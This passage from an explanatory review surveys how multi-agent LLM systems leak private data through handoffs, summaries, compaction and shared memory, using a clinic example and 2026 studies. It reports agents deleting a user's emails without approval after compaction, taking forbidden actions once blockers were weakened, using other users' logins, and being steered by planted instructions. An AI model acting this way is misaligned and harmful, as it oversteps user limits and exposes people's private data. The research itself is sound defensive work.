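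Low leakage can mean that the agents passed on wrong values. If the lookup agent invents a phone number, the real one doesn't leak, but the taxi driver can't call the patient. LlamaIndex had a leakage rate of 0.50%, but its agents got only 36.23% of the checkable values right. Wrong values don't explain the whole gap between the two groups, though, which remained large when the researchers counted only exact values.

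The low rate for OpenAI's toolkit is surprising because the toolkit passes on the entire history by default. One possible explanation is that the harness, rather than an agent, forwards the history, so a search of the messages that agents write could miss it. The rates also appear to be shares of individual recorded events rather than whole runs, so they aren't comparable with AgentLeak's.

### A sanitiser that takes the recipient into account

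Ogundoyin and Ikram also built RECONS, a sanitiser that checks data before it reaches the next agent or tool. RECONS looks for sensitive values, decides whether the recipient is allowed to have each one, and alters any that are not allowed. It can encrypt an account number while keeping its format, replace a name with a pseudonym, rewrite a sentence or delete the value. In the clinic, it should pass the address to the booking agent and remove the diagnosis.

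The researchers tested RECONS on 405 scenarios not used to develop it. Of the values it should have blocked, 29.25% remained accessible, compared with 96.7% without a sanitiser. Blanket redaction, which deletes every sensitive value it detects, did about as well, at 28.3%. But RECONS preserved 94.1% of the values that recipients were entitled to see, while blanket redaction preserved 20.5%.

There is little evidence for that advantage, since only 10 of the 405 scenarios contained a value that the policy allowed. The paper also reports a preservation rate of 0% for runs without a sanitiser, which is hard to understand because nothing had altered the data in those runs.

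In a further test, the researchers replaced the recipient check with a fixed list of allowed fields. The system preserved all the permitted values, and the share of forbidden values that remained accessible rose only slightly, to 29.81%. Most of the gain over blanket redaction therefore seems to come from having any list of allowed fields. The recipient check should matter more in workflows where many fields are appropriate for one agent and inappropriate for another, but the tested scenarios contained few such cases.

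Detection was the main weakness. RECONS failed to flag 95.5% of the forbidden values that remained accessible, so it could not check their recipients. It did worst with information that is sensitive because of its meaning, such as a diagnosis or a legal strategy, and left 55.7% of those values accessible.

### Facts that no single agent reveals

Even a perfect detector of sensitive values could miss a fact that no single message contains. *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* illustrates this compositional leakage with three agents at a company. One matches customer numbers to names, another matches them to purchases, and the third has insurance claims. Someone asks about one customer and learns from the first agent that his name is John, from the second that he bought a blood pressure monitor and a cholesterol test kit, and from the third that he has no diagnosed heart condition. Together,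 the answers suggest that John is worried about an undiagnosed heart problem, which none of the agents had on record.

In 119 test scenarios, an attacking agent questioned several defending agents. The attacker received a correct plan for combining their answers, so the results are close to a worst case. The tests also included harmless conclusions, because a company may have good reasons to combine its data, and a defence that refuses every question would be useless.

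In each cell of the table, the first figure is the share of sensitive conclusions the defenders blocked, and the second is the share of harmless ones they allowed.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning only | 31.1% / 68.9% | 34.1% / 65.9% | 70.5% / 63.6% |
| Estimating what the questioner knows and wants | 88.8% / 57.1% | 96.6% / 52.9% | 94.2% / 61.6% |
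| Sharing past questions and answers, then voting | 86.5% / 70.2% | 89.9% / 69.7% | 88.0% / 66.3% |

With step-by-step reasoning alone, each defender considered only its own data, and two of the three models let most sensitive conclusions through. When asked to estimate what the questioner wanted and already knew, defenders blocked far more of these conclusions, but also more harmless requests. In the voting defence, the defenders showed each other their earlier exchanges with the questioner, and one vote to refuse was enough to block an answer. This allowed more harmless conclusions while still blocking most sensitive ones. Even so, the defenders handled both the sensitive and the harmless version of a scenario correctly in only 53% to 62% of cases.

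Voting was not clearly the best defence for every model. GPT-5 blocked 92.1% of sensitive conclusions and allowed 64.0% of harmless ones when each agent had only its own query history and a list of sensitive combinations. The voting defence also used such a list, so a developer would have to anticipate which facts become sensitive together. Voting could itself cause a leak by AgentLeak's standard, because the agents recognise a dangerous combination by pooling their earlier answers, which puts the separate pieces of John's story in one internal channel.

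Ogundoyin and Ikram looked for compositional leakage in their own runs and found none. They checked 172,949 pairs of agents to see whether the two agents' combined information revealed a value that neither had alone. An automated judge flagged 503 pairs, but the researchers rejected them all because one agent already had the value in 60 pairs and the other 443 contained no evidence of it.

The two results are compatible because *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts* divides a secret among agents and gives the attacker a plan for reassembling it, while AgentLeak's scenarios were not designed around divided secrets. Compositional leakage is a danger when someone can question several agents about the same person, but these studies are little evidence that it happens often in routine handoffs.

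## Summaries that keep facts and lose the limits on their use

A handoff can also cause a leak by leaving out a limit on sharing a fact. Suppose the receptionist tells the lookup agent that the patient has dialysis at 9:00 on Thursday, and adds "do not tell the taxi firm why". The lookup agent writes a summary for the booking agent: "Taxi from home address, Thursday, for dialysis at 9:00." The booking agent has only this summary, where dialysis looks like an ordinary detail of the trip, so the agent may well copy the reason into the driver's notes.

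The receptionist's instruction is a boundary marker, meaning words that limit how a fact may be used. A handoff with too much information would also have included the diagnosis, but it would have included the marker too.

### What survives a 25-word limit

In *Facts Without Rules*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) measured how well markers and facts survive a handoff. They wrote 36 workplace scenarios, called BOUND-Handoff, in seven fields that include scheduling, personnel work and medical administration. Each scenario has a short transcript that mixes facts the next agent needs with sensitive details it doesn't need. The transcripts contain 72 boundary markers: 24 restrict the audience ("for the coordinator only"), 24 forbid a disclosure, 14 mark a fact as uncertain, and 10 mark a fact as told in confidence ("Alex told me this privately").

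Several models wrote handoffs from these transcripts, and another model scored every marker and needed fact. An item scored 1 if the handoff preserved it, 0.75 if paraphrased, 0.35 if weakened and 0 if omitted. Marker survival is the average score for the markers, and fact survival is the average for the needed facts. The scoring model's results matched human labels on 92 of 100 sampled items.

The baseline used 180 handoffs per model in five formats, from an open summary to a form with separate fields for facts and markers. The researchers then limited handoffs to 40 words, and finally to a single sentence of 25 words.

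| Model | Handoff | Marker survival | Fact survival |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | Baseline | 0.954 | 0.994 |
| GPT-5-mini | 40 words | 0.919 | 0.990 |
| GPT-5-mini | 25 words | 0.690 | 0.997 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | Baseline | 0.880 | 0.980 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 40 words | 0.774 | 0.979 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | 25 words | 0.580 | 0.972 |
| Qwen3-32B | Baseline | 0.915 | 0.986 |
| Qwen3-32B | 40 words | 0.711 | 1.000 |
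| Qwen3-32B | 25 words | 0.557 | 0.977 |

On GPT-5-mini, the 25-word limit reduced marker survival from 0.954 to 0.690, while fact survival stayed at 0.99 or above. Across the three models, 25% to 39% of markers disappeared completely at 25 words, but none of the needed facts did. A larger model, which the paper calls only a "flagship", scored 0.526 for markers and 0.983 for facts under the same limit. The abstract gives marker survival as about 0.80 for open summaries and 0.57 at 25 words, close to DeepSeek's results but not to GPT-5-mini's.

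The transcripts average only 29 words, and most baseline handoffs were longer than the transcript they came from. Even at 25 words, GPT-5-mini shortened the text by less than half on average. The experiment therefore shows which kind of information is lost first, but not how much a model would lose when it summarises hours of work.

Scores also varied widely by type of marker. With the 25-word limit, GPT-5-mini scored 0.865 on markers that forbid a disclosure and 0.806 on those that restrict the audience, but only 0.285 on those that indicate something was said in confidence. DeepSeek scored 0.675, 0.815 and 0.075 on the same three types. The receptionist's "do not tell the taxi firm why" forbids a disclosure, so it would be more likely to stay in the summary than the overall scores suggest. If she had written "the patient told me this privately", the limit would probably have disappeared.

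The researchers repeated the measurement on 493 agent records from PrivacyLens, an existing privacy dataset, to check that their own scenarios had not caused the result. They treated each record's rule about who may receive an item as its marker. Marker survival was lower than in their own scenarios, at 0.47 in open summaries and 0.28 in shortened ones, while fact survival was at least 0.95.

Why models drop markers is still unclear. When Wang, Goyal and colleagues labelled the same markers as instructions instead of context, survival changed by no more than about 0.07 in either direction. This is evidence against the idea that models drop markers because they treat them as background to the facts.

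### How the wording of a limit affects leakage

Losing a marker causes a leak only if the next agent would have obeyed the marker. To test this, the researchers gave agents handoffs that all contained the sensitive fact and varied only the marker's wording. They tested each wording in 12 scenarios with four versions of the final request, such as a plain request or one for an audit trail, for a total of 48 outputs per wording.

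They scored the outputs in two ways. Exact scoring searches for listed phrases and their known variants. Semantic scoring uses a model to also count paraphrases and hints about the kind of secret involved. Each cell gives the number of leaks out of 48, first by exact scoring and then by semantic scoring.

| Marker | GPT-5-mini | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44 / 48 | 38 / 47 | 35 / 48 |
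| "Use discretion" | 35 / 44 | 24 / 36 | 18 / 31 |
| Soft suggestion ("please consider not disclosing") | 6 / 10 | 5 / 6 | 2 / 1 |
| Explicit constraint ("X is confidential") | 2 / 8 | 2 / 3 | 3 / 4 |
| Imperative ("do not disclose X") | 2 / 2 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 2 |

The largest drop comes between "use discretion" and the soft suggestion. Both are polite, but only the suggestion specifies the action to avoid. A summary that turned the receptionist's instruction into "please handle with discretion" would still mention privacy but would do little to protect the patient.

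Agents seldom add a missing limit themselves. Nearly all of 40 handoffs written without any privacy cue passed on the sensitive fact, but only three included words restricting its use.

The researchers also ran a control without a handoff, in which a single agent read the original transcript with its markers intact. GPT-5-mini leaked in 20 of 48 outputs and DeepSeek in 11. When agents received a handoff that contained the sensitive fact and an explicit marker, GPT-5-mini leaked in 2 outputs and DeepSeek in 1.

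The control shows that these leaks can happen without a second agent. A single clinic agent could read the receptionist's instruction and still leak the information to the taxi firm. Wang, Goyal and colleagues attribute the difference to how directly the text states the limit, though a transcript and a prepared handoff also differ in other ways. The flagship model leaked in only 1 of 48 outputs when given the raw transcript, so stronger models may depend less on the wording.

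### Three repairs

The first repair changed the instructions for writing the handoff. Across six kinds of instruction and format, including ordinary summaries, GPT-5-mini leaked in 58 of 288 final outputs and DeepSeek in 42. When told to preserve markers, GPT-5-mini leaked in 10 of 48 outputs, compared with 8 for an ordinary summary. An instruction to pass on as little as possible eliminated DeepSeek's leaks, but GPT-5-mini still leaked in 8 of 48 outputs.

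Redaction was more thorough. Before each handoff reached the next agent, software deleted every phrase on that scenario's forbidden list. Exact leaks fell to 0 of 288 for both models, but paraphrases remained. One output no longer contained "lost their job" but included a warning against sharing "employment status or related details", which reveals much the same thing. Two outside annotators checked 130 outputs and agreed that 10 leaked information. They disagreed about another 27, so 10 is a conservative count.

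The third repair attached a list of allowed audiences to each fact, which is the allowed set arranged by fact instead of by recipient. In the clinic, the list for the address would include the taxi firm, and the list for the diagnosis would be empty. The next agent was instructed to mention a fact only if the intended audience was on its list. With correct lists, neither GPT-5-mini nor DeepSeek leaked in any of 48 outputs.

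The researchers then introduced errors into the lists. About half allowed a sensitive fact and half blocked a needed one, so the errors could both increase leakage and reduce task success.

| Errors in the lists | GPT-5-mini leaks | GPT-5-mini task success | DeepSeek leaks | DeepSeek task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0/48 | 1.000 | 0/48 | 1.000 |
| 5% | 2/48 | 0.990 | 3/48 | 0.979 |
| 10% | 4/48 | 0.948 | 4/48 | 0.979 |
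| 20% | 9/48 | 0.938 | 9/48 | 0.896 |
| 30% | 11/48 | 0.906 | 15/48 | 0.865 |

The error-free result is an upper bound on what such lists can achieve, because the researchers filled them in from their own answer key. A real system would have to infer from the conversation who may receive each fact. Liu (2026), in *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory*, avoids interpreting the text by basing each item's audience on who was present when the agent recorded it.

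The list format alone does not prevent leaks. When the researchers reversed the permissions but kept the lists, GPT-5-mini leaked in 44 of 48 outputs and DeepSeek in 38, about as many as with no marker. In the same test, a clear marker in ordinary prose protected the fact as well as a correct list did. A list is easier for software to check, but these results don't suggest that models obey it more reliably than a plain prohibition.

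### Several summaries in a row

Wang, Goyal and colleagues also passed information through three handoffs, with each agent seeing only the previous agent's record. When agents retrieved only part of that record, marker survival fell by 0.381 for GPT-5-mini and 0.277 for DeepSeek between the first handoff and the third. When they received the whole record, the decline was small enough to be due to chance.

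Leakage did not rise steadily as the markers disappeared, because later handoffs sometimes lost the sensitive fact as well. Suppose that after one handoff, 80 of 100 summaries contain the patient's diagnosis and 50 of those also contain the marker, leaving 30 with an unprotected diagnosis. If only 15 summaries contain the diagnosis after three handoffs, and none has the marker, the number of unprotected diagnoses has halved even though every marker is gone. The leak rate can therefore fall while more of the rules are being lost. If a later agent looks the patient up again, it will have the diagnosis in its context without the receptionist's instruction.

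The same loss can occur with only one agent. When an agent's history nears the maximum length its model can accept, the harness often replaces it with a summary, which is called compaction. In February 2026, Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, asked an OpenClaw agent to suggest which emails to delete and to wait for her approval. It deleted emails without asking. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue as explaining that her large inbox had triggered compaction, which "lost my original instruction". *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that the same workflow had run successfully for weeks on a test inbox.

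In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recreated the incident with the open model gpt-oss-120b. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email without approval before compaction, but did so in 30 sessions afterwards. The summary had dropped the user's instruction in 28 of those 30. Repeating the instruction after compaction reduced the sessions with unapproved deletions to 13, so the agent sometimes broke the rule even when it had it.

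In broader tests, the summaries kept 17% of such instructions on average. When a small model copied the user's constraints into a separate register and the harness added that register to each summary, more than 90% were kept.

The loss appears less severe with newer models and real conversations. In *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) found that across 44 real coding sessions, the next summary kept 81% of 269 user constraints. The results probably differ partly because Wang, Zhang and colleagues mostly inserted their constraints into long, unrelated conversations and used mainly smaller open models to write the summaries.

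In the real sessions, summaries dropped 6.2% of requirements about what to build, but 35.9% of instructions about how to work and 36.8% of instructions about what to leave alone. An agent can often recover a lost requirement by rereading its own files, but a prohibition may exist only in the conversation.

Salle and colleagues also tracked three rules against cheating in long programming tasks. On average, the first summary omitted 0.92 of the three rules and the tenth omitted 1.93, because each later summary drew on an earlier one that had already lost some of them. The summaries omitted these rules despite instructions to keep the user's constraints. Averaged over all summaries, Claude Opus 4.6 omitted 0.51 rules and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73.

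### When "must" becomes "maybe"

A rule can remain in a summary but no longer have any effect. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls this constraint drift. In the clinic, "do not tell the taxi firm why" might become "the patient would prefer some privacy about her treatment". The booking agent could read that sentence and still put the diagnosis in the notes.

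*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies this with blockers, which are unmet conditions that forbid an action. In one example, a reviewing agent finds that a document needs security approval before it can leave the company. The handoff mentions the missing approval but describes it as a formality, and the next agent asks to send the document.

The main experiment had 1,296 runs on invented office tasks, and the reviewing agent correctly identified the blocker in every run. When the handoff carried the blocker unchanged, it always remained binding and no agent took the forbidden action. When the handoff left the missing approval for the next agent to sort out, 76.7% of blockers were no longer binding and 60.8% of runs ended in the forbidden action. After several rounds of compression, more blockers were no longer binding (97.2%), but fewer runs ended in the forbidden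 action (31.9%).

The researchers deliberately applied pressures that could weaken the blocker and told the next agent to treat mere caveats as no obstacle, so these rates don't estimate how often ordinary handoffs fail. Models still differed widely. Across all conditions, GPT-5.4-mini never took a forbidden action, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro with extended reasoning took one in 58.3% of runs.

Sun and colleagues then tested a repair on 64 handoffs, nearly all of them damaged, and ran each through two executing agents. The repair restored the full state of the blocker: the order to stop, the missing condition, the person who could resolve it and a safe alternative. The share of runs in which the agent recognised the blocker rose from 6.2% to 99.2%, and forbidden actions fell from 85.2% to zero. The repair also replaced the recommended action with the safe alternative, which made the right choice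 easier.

In another test, the researchers kept the same handoffs but told the executing agent to check for authorisation before acting. Forbidden actions fell to 1.6%, but 95.3% of the handoffs still contained a blocker that was no longer stated as binding. Nearly all of these runs would pass a test of the final action, but any later agent that used the same handoff without the check would be working from the weakened rule.

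## Leaks between sessions and between users

The clinic's system books a taxi for one patient and then for another. If the first patient's address or diagnosis appears in the second booking, the harness must have supplied it, because the model keeps nothing between sessions.

Either the harness or the model can cause a leak between sessions or users. The harness is at fault if it supplies data that the current session isn't authorized to access, whatever the model does next. If the session is authorized to use the data but the model sends it to the wrong recipient, the model is at fault. A better model can limit the damage from a harness fault but can't correct the fault itself.

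### A session key that loads the wrong history

A harness that serves many people stores each conversation's history under a key. When a message arrives, the harness works out the key and loads the matching history. Suppose the clinic's developer used the receptionist's desk number as the key. Both bookings come from the same desk, so the second request loads the first patient's history, including all five fields of her record. Even if the model fills in the right address, the harness has already exposed the first patient's record in the second patient's session.

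Even with a correct key, users can receive each other's data if the underlying software mixes up replies. In 2023, ChatGPT exposed some users' data to other users, and *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, traces the fault to a reused connection. Services often keep a few connections to a data store open and reuse them for successive requests. If a request ends before its reply arrives, the next request on that connection can receive a reply meant for someone else.

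Many agents also need more than one key. AAIF's *Agent memory* notes that LangGraph separates the saved state of one conversation from stores shared across conversations. The clinic would need a new key for each booking's history and a lasting key for each patient's preferences. A developer who keys the histories correctly could still save every patient's preferences under the same key.

### Pooled memory without an owner filter

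*RedMem-Store* (2026) describes two ways to store memories for many users. The harness can give each user a separate collection with its own indexes, log and settings, or it can pool everyone's memories and filter each search by user. Pooling spreads the overhead across users. That matters for a service like RedNote, the Chinese social platform in the paper, which has memories for 400 million users.

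A search of such a store usually ranks entries by similarity of meaning. When the clinic's agent looks for notes about a trip to the kidney unit, the closest match may be a note about another dialysis patient. Unless the search filters notes by owner, the harness puts that note in the context, and the patients with the most similar circumstances are the most likely to get mixed up.

Lin, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents*, write the missing rule as

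R(q, π, M) ⊆ { m ∈ M : π ∈ scope(m) }

Any search of an agent's memory must return only entries that the user making the query is allowed to see.

The survey also covers *MemLeak*, a 2026 study by Mudgal and colleagues, which attributes leaks between users to retrieval from a shared store. In its experiments with synthetic users, each of three fixes blocked the leak: giving each user a separate partition, filtering the search by owner, and checking each result's owner before adding it to the context. A different 2026 paper, also called *MemLeak*, tests whether a fact deleted in one form can resurface from another in agents that store images.

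tianpan.co disagrees about the last of these fixes, and argues that the database itself must enforce the separation because filtering after retrieval does not close the gap. A late check can work, as Mudgal and colleagues found, but only if every route to the memory includes it. It can also leave the agent with nothing, because other users' entries may have taken all the places in the search results.

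Developers sometimes forget to restrict a route to stored memories, and the harness was at fault in all three of the following cases. In Open WebUI, an interface for running language models, a new user's memory list was correctly empty, but a search returned other people's memories, according to Corgea's *Open WebUI has inconsistent authorization controls within memories API*. OSV's *CVE-2026-85093* (2026) records a similar fault in Cheshire Cat AI, where anyone with permission to read memories could page through every user's stored conversations. AgentMemory failed the isolation test in *Structured Belief State and the First Precision-Aware Benchmark for LLM Memory Retrieval* (2026), and a later bug report identified a missing filter in its shared search function.

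### From exposure to harm

How much damage an unfiltered search does depends partly on the model. So, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Credential Is It?*, separated the steps in AppWorld, a simulated set of apps with 99 users. They pooled 763 past logins in one memory and split the chance of harm into three factors:

Pr[S] = Pr[E] × Pr[B | E] × Pr[S | B]

E means that another user's login reaches the agent's context, B means that the agent uses that login, and S means that the other user's account changes. The memory store and the search determine whether E happens, while B depends on the model and on how the memory is worded.

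In the main configuration, the search returned another user's login for 84.7% of the apps that the tasks required. Across 54 configurations, the rate ranged from 28.9% to 99.6%, and only a separate store for each user eliminated this exposure. But agents seldom used the logins they saw. DeepSeek Flash used another person's login in 0 of 60 runs when the notes described earlier tasks, and in 3 of 60 when the notes read as facts about the current user.

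The researchers then replaced the user's login with someone else's but worded it as the user's own record. Seven models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Sol, used it in 28 to 33 of 35 runs each. This stress test does not estimate how often such misuse happens. Naming the owner beside each login cut misuse from 92 runs to 1 across 305 pairs of runs that differed only in the names. When the notes wrongly named the current user as the owner, much of the misuse returned.

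### Why the model should not choose the customer

Each request to a memory or database must specify whose data it concerns, and a careless design lets the model supply that information. Suppose the booking system serves ten clinics, each a tenant (a customer organisation that shares the service with others). The patient lookup tool takes a clinic number as an argument and checks that the person using the agent may access that clinic.

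In an ordinary program, the code determines the clinic number, but in an agent, the model writes it after reading everything in its context. A referral letter that mentions another clinic could lead the model to enter that clinic's number, by accident or because someone planted an instruction. The access check refuses the request if the user is a receptionist with access to one clinic, but allows it if the user is a regional manager with access to all ten, even though the manager asked about only one.

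Baig, Gillani and colleagues (2026), in *The Stochastic Deputy*, express the resulting exposure as

Reachable(p) = the union of Rows(t) for every tenant t in E(p)

E(p) is the set of tenants that user p may access. A call with one wrong argument can reach any data in that set, even if the task concerns a single tenant. Testing the model cannot rule this out, because the model can produce different arguments for the same input.

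Their remedy is to remove the tenant from the tool's arguments. The server reads the tenant from the user's credential, which the login system has signed, and restricts the database query to that tenant. The model can then request Thursday's appointments but cannot specify another clinic.

Baig and colleagues compared the designs in 373 trials with eight model configurations. In 41 trials, the agent had a plausible reason to request another tenant's data, and it did so in 26 of them. The tool's check worked as designed but allowed all 26 requests. When the tool had no tenant argument, the agent could not make such a request through a tool call, although an agent that can alter the stored scope can get around this protection.

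A manager who works with ten clinics still has to choose one. In the proposed design, a separate tool lists the permitted clinics and the server checks the choice. This limits the agent to those ten clinics but does not stop it from picking the wrong one, so a system that needs strict separation would have to fix the choice of clinic when the session opens.

### Memory that a team shares on purpose

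An owner filter would defeat the purpose of a shared team memory. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) gives the example of a research group whose agent records useful methods in a common playbook. One member's crystallography settings may reveal an unpublished project, and the agent may mention them when a colleague asks what the group is doing. The harness lets everyone read the playbook, but the model determines what is written in it and what is repeated from it.

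*PiSAs* (Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues, 2026) tested such decisions in 265 workplace scenarios. It labelled each fact by whether the task needed it and which users were allowed to know it. To schedule a meeting, for instance, an agent needs to know that an employee is busy from 10 to 11, but not that she has a medical appointment. Using a fact the task does not need is an appropriateness violation. Letting a fact reach a user who should not have it is a visibility violation, even if the task needs that fact.

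The researchers varied both the memory and the arrangement of agents. Private memory gave each agent its own store, shared memory gave all agents one store they could all read and write, and hybrid memory gave them both. The rate of visibility violations was 10.1% with private memory, while hybrid memory raised it from 11.0% to 36.5%. Agents with hybrid memory often failed to keep sensitive facts in their private stores.

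Memory also helped agents leave out facts the task did not need. Gupta and colleagues designed every scenario so that agents could complete the task without any violation, and they conclude that the models' poor judgement is the main obstacle. The harness still determines how far a mistake spreads, because the whole team can read a misplaced entry in a shared store.

Visibility violations include facts in a user's agent or memory even if that user never reads them, so a violation can be exposure rather than a leak. Human annotators agreed with 80.6% of the visibility labels, so the labels are open to some dispute.

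A shared memory store can enforce finer access limits than one memory per team. In *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues (2026) describe three nested scopes: one agent, a fleet of cooperating agents, and the whole tenant. They tested MemClaw, a commercial memory service, by sending requests to the live system. The tests did not involve the model's judgement, so any failure was in the harness, the software around the model.

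The tests measured both leaks and misses, because a store that returned nothing would never leak. About 44% of search probes across fleets returned a memory the searcher should not have received, and about one in seven authorised probes missed a memory it should have found. A separate test of how new facts spread found no leakage between fleets. The search interface treats the fleet as an optional filter, which may explain the difference.

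The study also found that an agent could fetch a memory directly by its identifier even if the memory belonged to another agent or fleet. On this route, the service checked only the tenant, not the narrower scopes. The service's operator fixed the fault during the study.

Even with access limits, the model's replies can leak information. *GateMem* (2026) tested seven methods for memory shared by several people, and none combined usefulness, access control and reliable forgetting. Some systems withheld a protected medical chart but confirmed its type in their replies.

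### When one user's rule changes another user's answer

Shared memory can do harm even when it reveals nothing private. Suppose a doctor asks the clinic's agent how many patients came "last year" and explains that she means the past 12 months, and the agent stores her definition. A manager who later asks the same question, meaning the calendar year, gets a count for the past 12 months with no sign that it covers the wrong period.

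Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe this as unintentional cross-user contamination in *No Attacker Needed*. Such contamination often passes the allowed-set test, because the manager may be entitled to know the doctor's definition. The harness and the model both contribute to the problem. The harness keeps the rule without recording whom it applies to, and the model treats it as applying to everyone.

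The researchers wrote 34 such rules, each sensible for the user who introduced it, and paired them with later tasks that GPT-4o agents had completed correctly without the rules. Some rules redefined a term, some changed how the agent processed data, for example by rounding, and others changed its procedure. One agent queried two hospital databases, MIMIC-III and eICU, and stored earlier questions with the code that answered them. The other worked in a simulated Slack workspace, where it could see every user's past conversations.

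The table gives the share of later runs in which the earlier user's rule changed the output. For the last column, a model rewrote each record to remove personal rules before the harness stored it.

| Setting | Redefined term | Data processing | Procedure | All rules | All rules, after rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | 59.3% | 68.9% | 44.4% | 59.6% | 41% |
| eICU | 88.9% | 66.7% | 63.6% | 70.7% | 33% |
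| Slack | 83.3% | 20.0% | 66.7% | 57.4% | 6% |

Rewriting nearly solved the problem in Slack, where the shared record was only conversation. In the hospital databases, rewriting removed the rule from the text but left it in the stored code, which the agent then reused. Software could find and delete a rounding rule if it occupies one line, but a procedural rule can shape the whole program. For procedural rules, rewriting reduced contamination only from 44% to 41% in MIMIC-III and from 64% to 50% in eICU.

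Users would have noticed few of the eICU failures. Before rewriting, 98% of them produced a wrong answer and 2% produced none. MIMIC-III's more complex tables made the borrowed code more likely to crash, and 41% of failures there produced no answer.

GPT-4o is now old, and Yang and colleagues chose rules that would conflict with the later tasks, so the rates do not estimate how often contamination happens at work. But they do show that searching for private data would miss some of the harm that shared memory causes.

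### Facts that surface in the wrong task

A memory can leak even when the harness retrieves it for the user it belongs to. Suppose the first patient tells the clinic's agent that she has lost her job and needs more time to pay a bill. A month later, the harness retrieves that memory while the agent is booking her a taxi, and the agent tells the taxi firm that she is unemployed when asking for a cheaper fare. An owner filter would not prevent this, because the memory is hers. The harness supplied more than the booking needed, but the model caused the leak by telling the firm about her job loss.

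Commercial products have this problem too. *FORGETMENOT* (2026) tested five agents in about 3,800 conversations and found that stored memories can appear in emails to third parties.

How a harness arranges memories affects how well the model keeps them apart. *Mitigating Unintended Memory Use in LLMs via Structured Memory* gave seven models the same memories with and without divisions by subject. Fixed divisions reduced leakage between subjects in six of the models, and divisions chosen to suit the memories reduced it in all seven. *HEAMS* (2026) instead had a model check whether the task clearly needed each retrieved memory. This greatly reduced leakage and made the agent slightly less helpful, but Lin, Hao and colleagues note that the agent also shared less of the information it was allowed to.

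Longer conversations give an agent more chances to reveal facts from its memory. *Loose Lips* (Sharma, Hussain and colleagues, 2026) paired agents that each had a persistent memory of a different invented person. One agent might represent a tenant and the other a landlord. The study used ten profiles, with an average of 147 personal facts each, and 49 kinds of task, which gave 4,410 pairings. Neither agent could read the other's memory, so a fact could pass between them only if an agent stated it.

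Across seven models, those that shared more of the facts a task needed also shared more facts that were inappropriate for it. Qwen3 4B Instruct shared 45.6% of the needed facts and 4.7% of the inappropriate ones, while Llama 3.1 8B shared 24.5% and 0.8%. Leakage rose by up to three times when conversations lengthened from one turn to six.

Sharma and colleagues conclude that more capable models leak more and that this is a structural feature of current agents. By "capable" they mean better at supplying the needed facts, not larger; smaller models often leaked more than larger ones. The study tested only seven open models from two older families, with at most 70 billion parameters, which is weak evidence for a claim about agents in general. Versions with extended reasoning leaked only about 0.4 percentage points more than those without.

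Compositional leakage can also span sessions. *Can Agents Keep Secrets They Were Never Told?* (2026) tests this with 288 invented cases and finds that the risk of a leak depends less on which facts a memory system returns than on how those facts connect.

### Files, caches and logs that outlive a session

A harness can close a session and delete its history without removing everything the session produced. Suppose the agent saved the first patient's booking in a working folder that the next session also uses. While looking for a booking template, the agent opens the old file and copies her address along with the layout. Although the model copied the address, the harness caused the leak by leaving the file where the next session could open it. The tool-call logs that Niu and colleagues examined pose the same risk.

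A cache can leak data between users without involving the model. To save money, some harnesses store answers and reuse them for similar questions. tianpan.co describes how, when two customers ask nearly the same question, the second receives the first one's answer, including the first one's data. The harness can prevent this by including the customer's identity in the key for every cached answer. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) says that caches deeper in the computing infrastructure can also reveal something about other users' queries, and recommends restricting those caches to one user or organisation.

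Deleting a memory may leave copies behind. *Memorization by Design in Foundation-Model Agents* (2026) points out that an agent may have copied the information into summaries, caches and embeddings (lists of numbers that a search uses to compare meanings). All five commercial agents in *FORGETMENOT* still leaked some information after users deleted memories, although complete deletion reduced the leakage substantially.

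Removing every copy can erase much of an agent's memory. Lin, Hao and colleagues describe LinEra, a system that records which parts of a conversation went into each memory and erases all the memories that depend on a deleted part. Deleting 1% of the conversation erased 73.0% of the memories when a model had summarised whole sessions, but only 3.8% when it had summarised four turns at a time.

### Why benchmarks that reset state miss these leaks

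Most benchmarks start each task with a fresh copy of the environment, so that one task cannot affect the next and researchers can compare results fairly. The reset also deletes the old histories, memories and files that could leak. An agent that mixes up its users' records could get a perfect privacy score, because each test contains only one user and one session.

A test for such a leak needs at least two sessions that hold different private data, and it must keep the stored state between them. A scripted model can make the test easy to repeat, and labels that follow data from one session into the next can show where it went. The test should also use two different logins, or it will miss faults in how the harness separates users.

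Few benchmarks test for leaks between sessions or between users. Gupta and colleagues compared eight earlier benchmarks based on contextual integrity. Two had several users and one let information build up over time, but none gave agents a persistent memory or labelled which users could know each fact. *Who Remembers What?* (2026) adds a separate layer of tests to tasks from seven established datasets, because their original checks did not measure what memory retains or leaks. These tests plant private files and check whether they appear in other users' sessions.

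A benchmark that keeps the state can still miss leaks between users if it checks only whether the agent completed the task. In the experiments by So and colleagues, 29 runs passed AppWorld's official check even though the agent had used another person's account. In one of these runs, which passed all nine tests, the agent ignored a label naming the account's owner and bought the requested earbuds with that person's saved card.

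## How a leak is detected

To detect a leak, a test must examine what the agents sent, because checking that the taxi came will not reveal one. Suppose the clinic's booking agent adds this note for the driver: "Insurance no. 4417-QX-902. Patient will be weak after treatment, please allow extra time." A text search can find the insurance number because it is copied exactly from the patient's record. The note's second sentence reveals much of the diagnosis without using any of the record's words, so a text search would miss it and the test needs another method.

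### Searching for canaries and known formats

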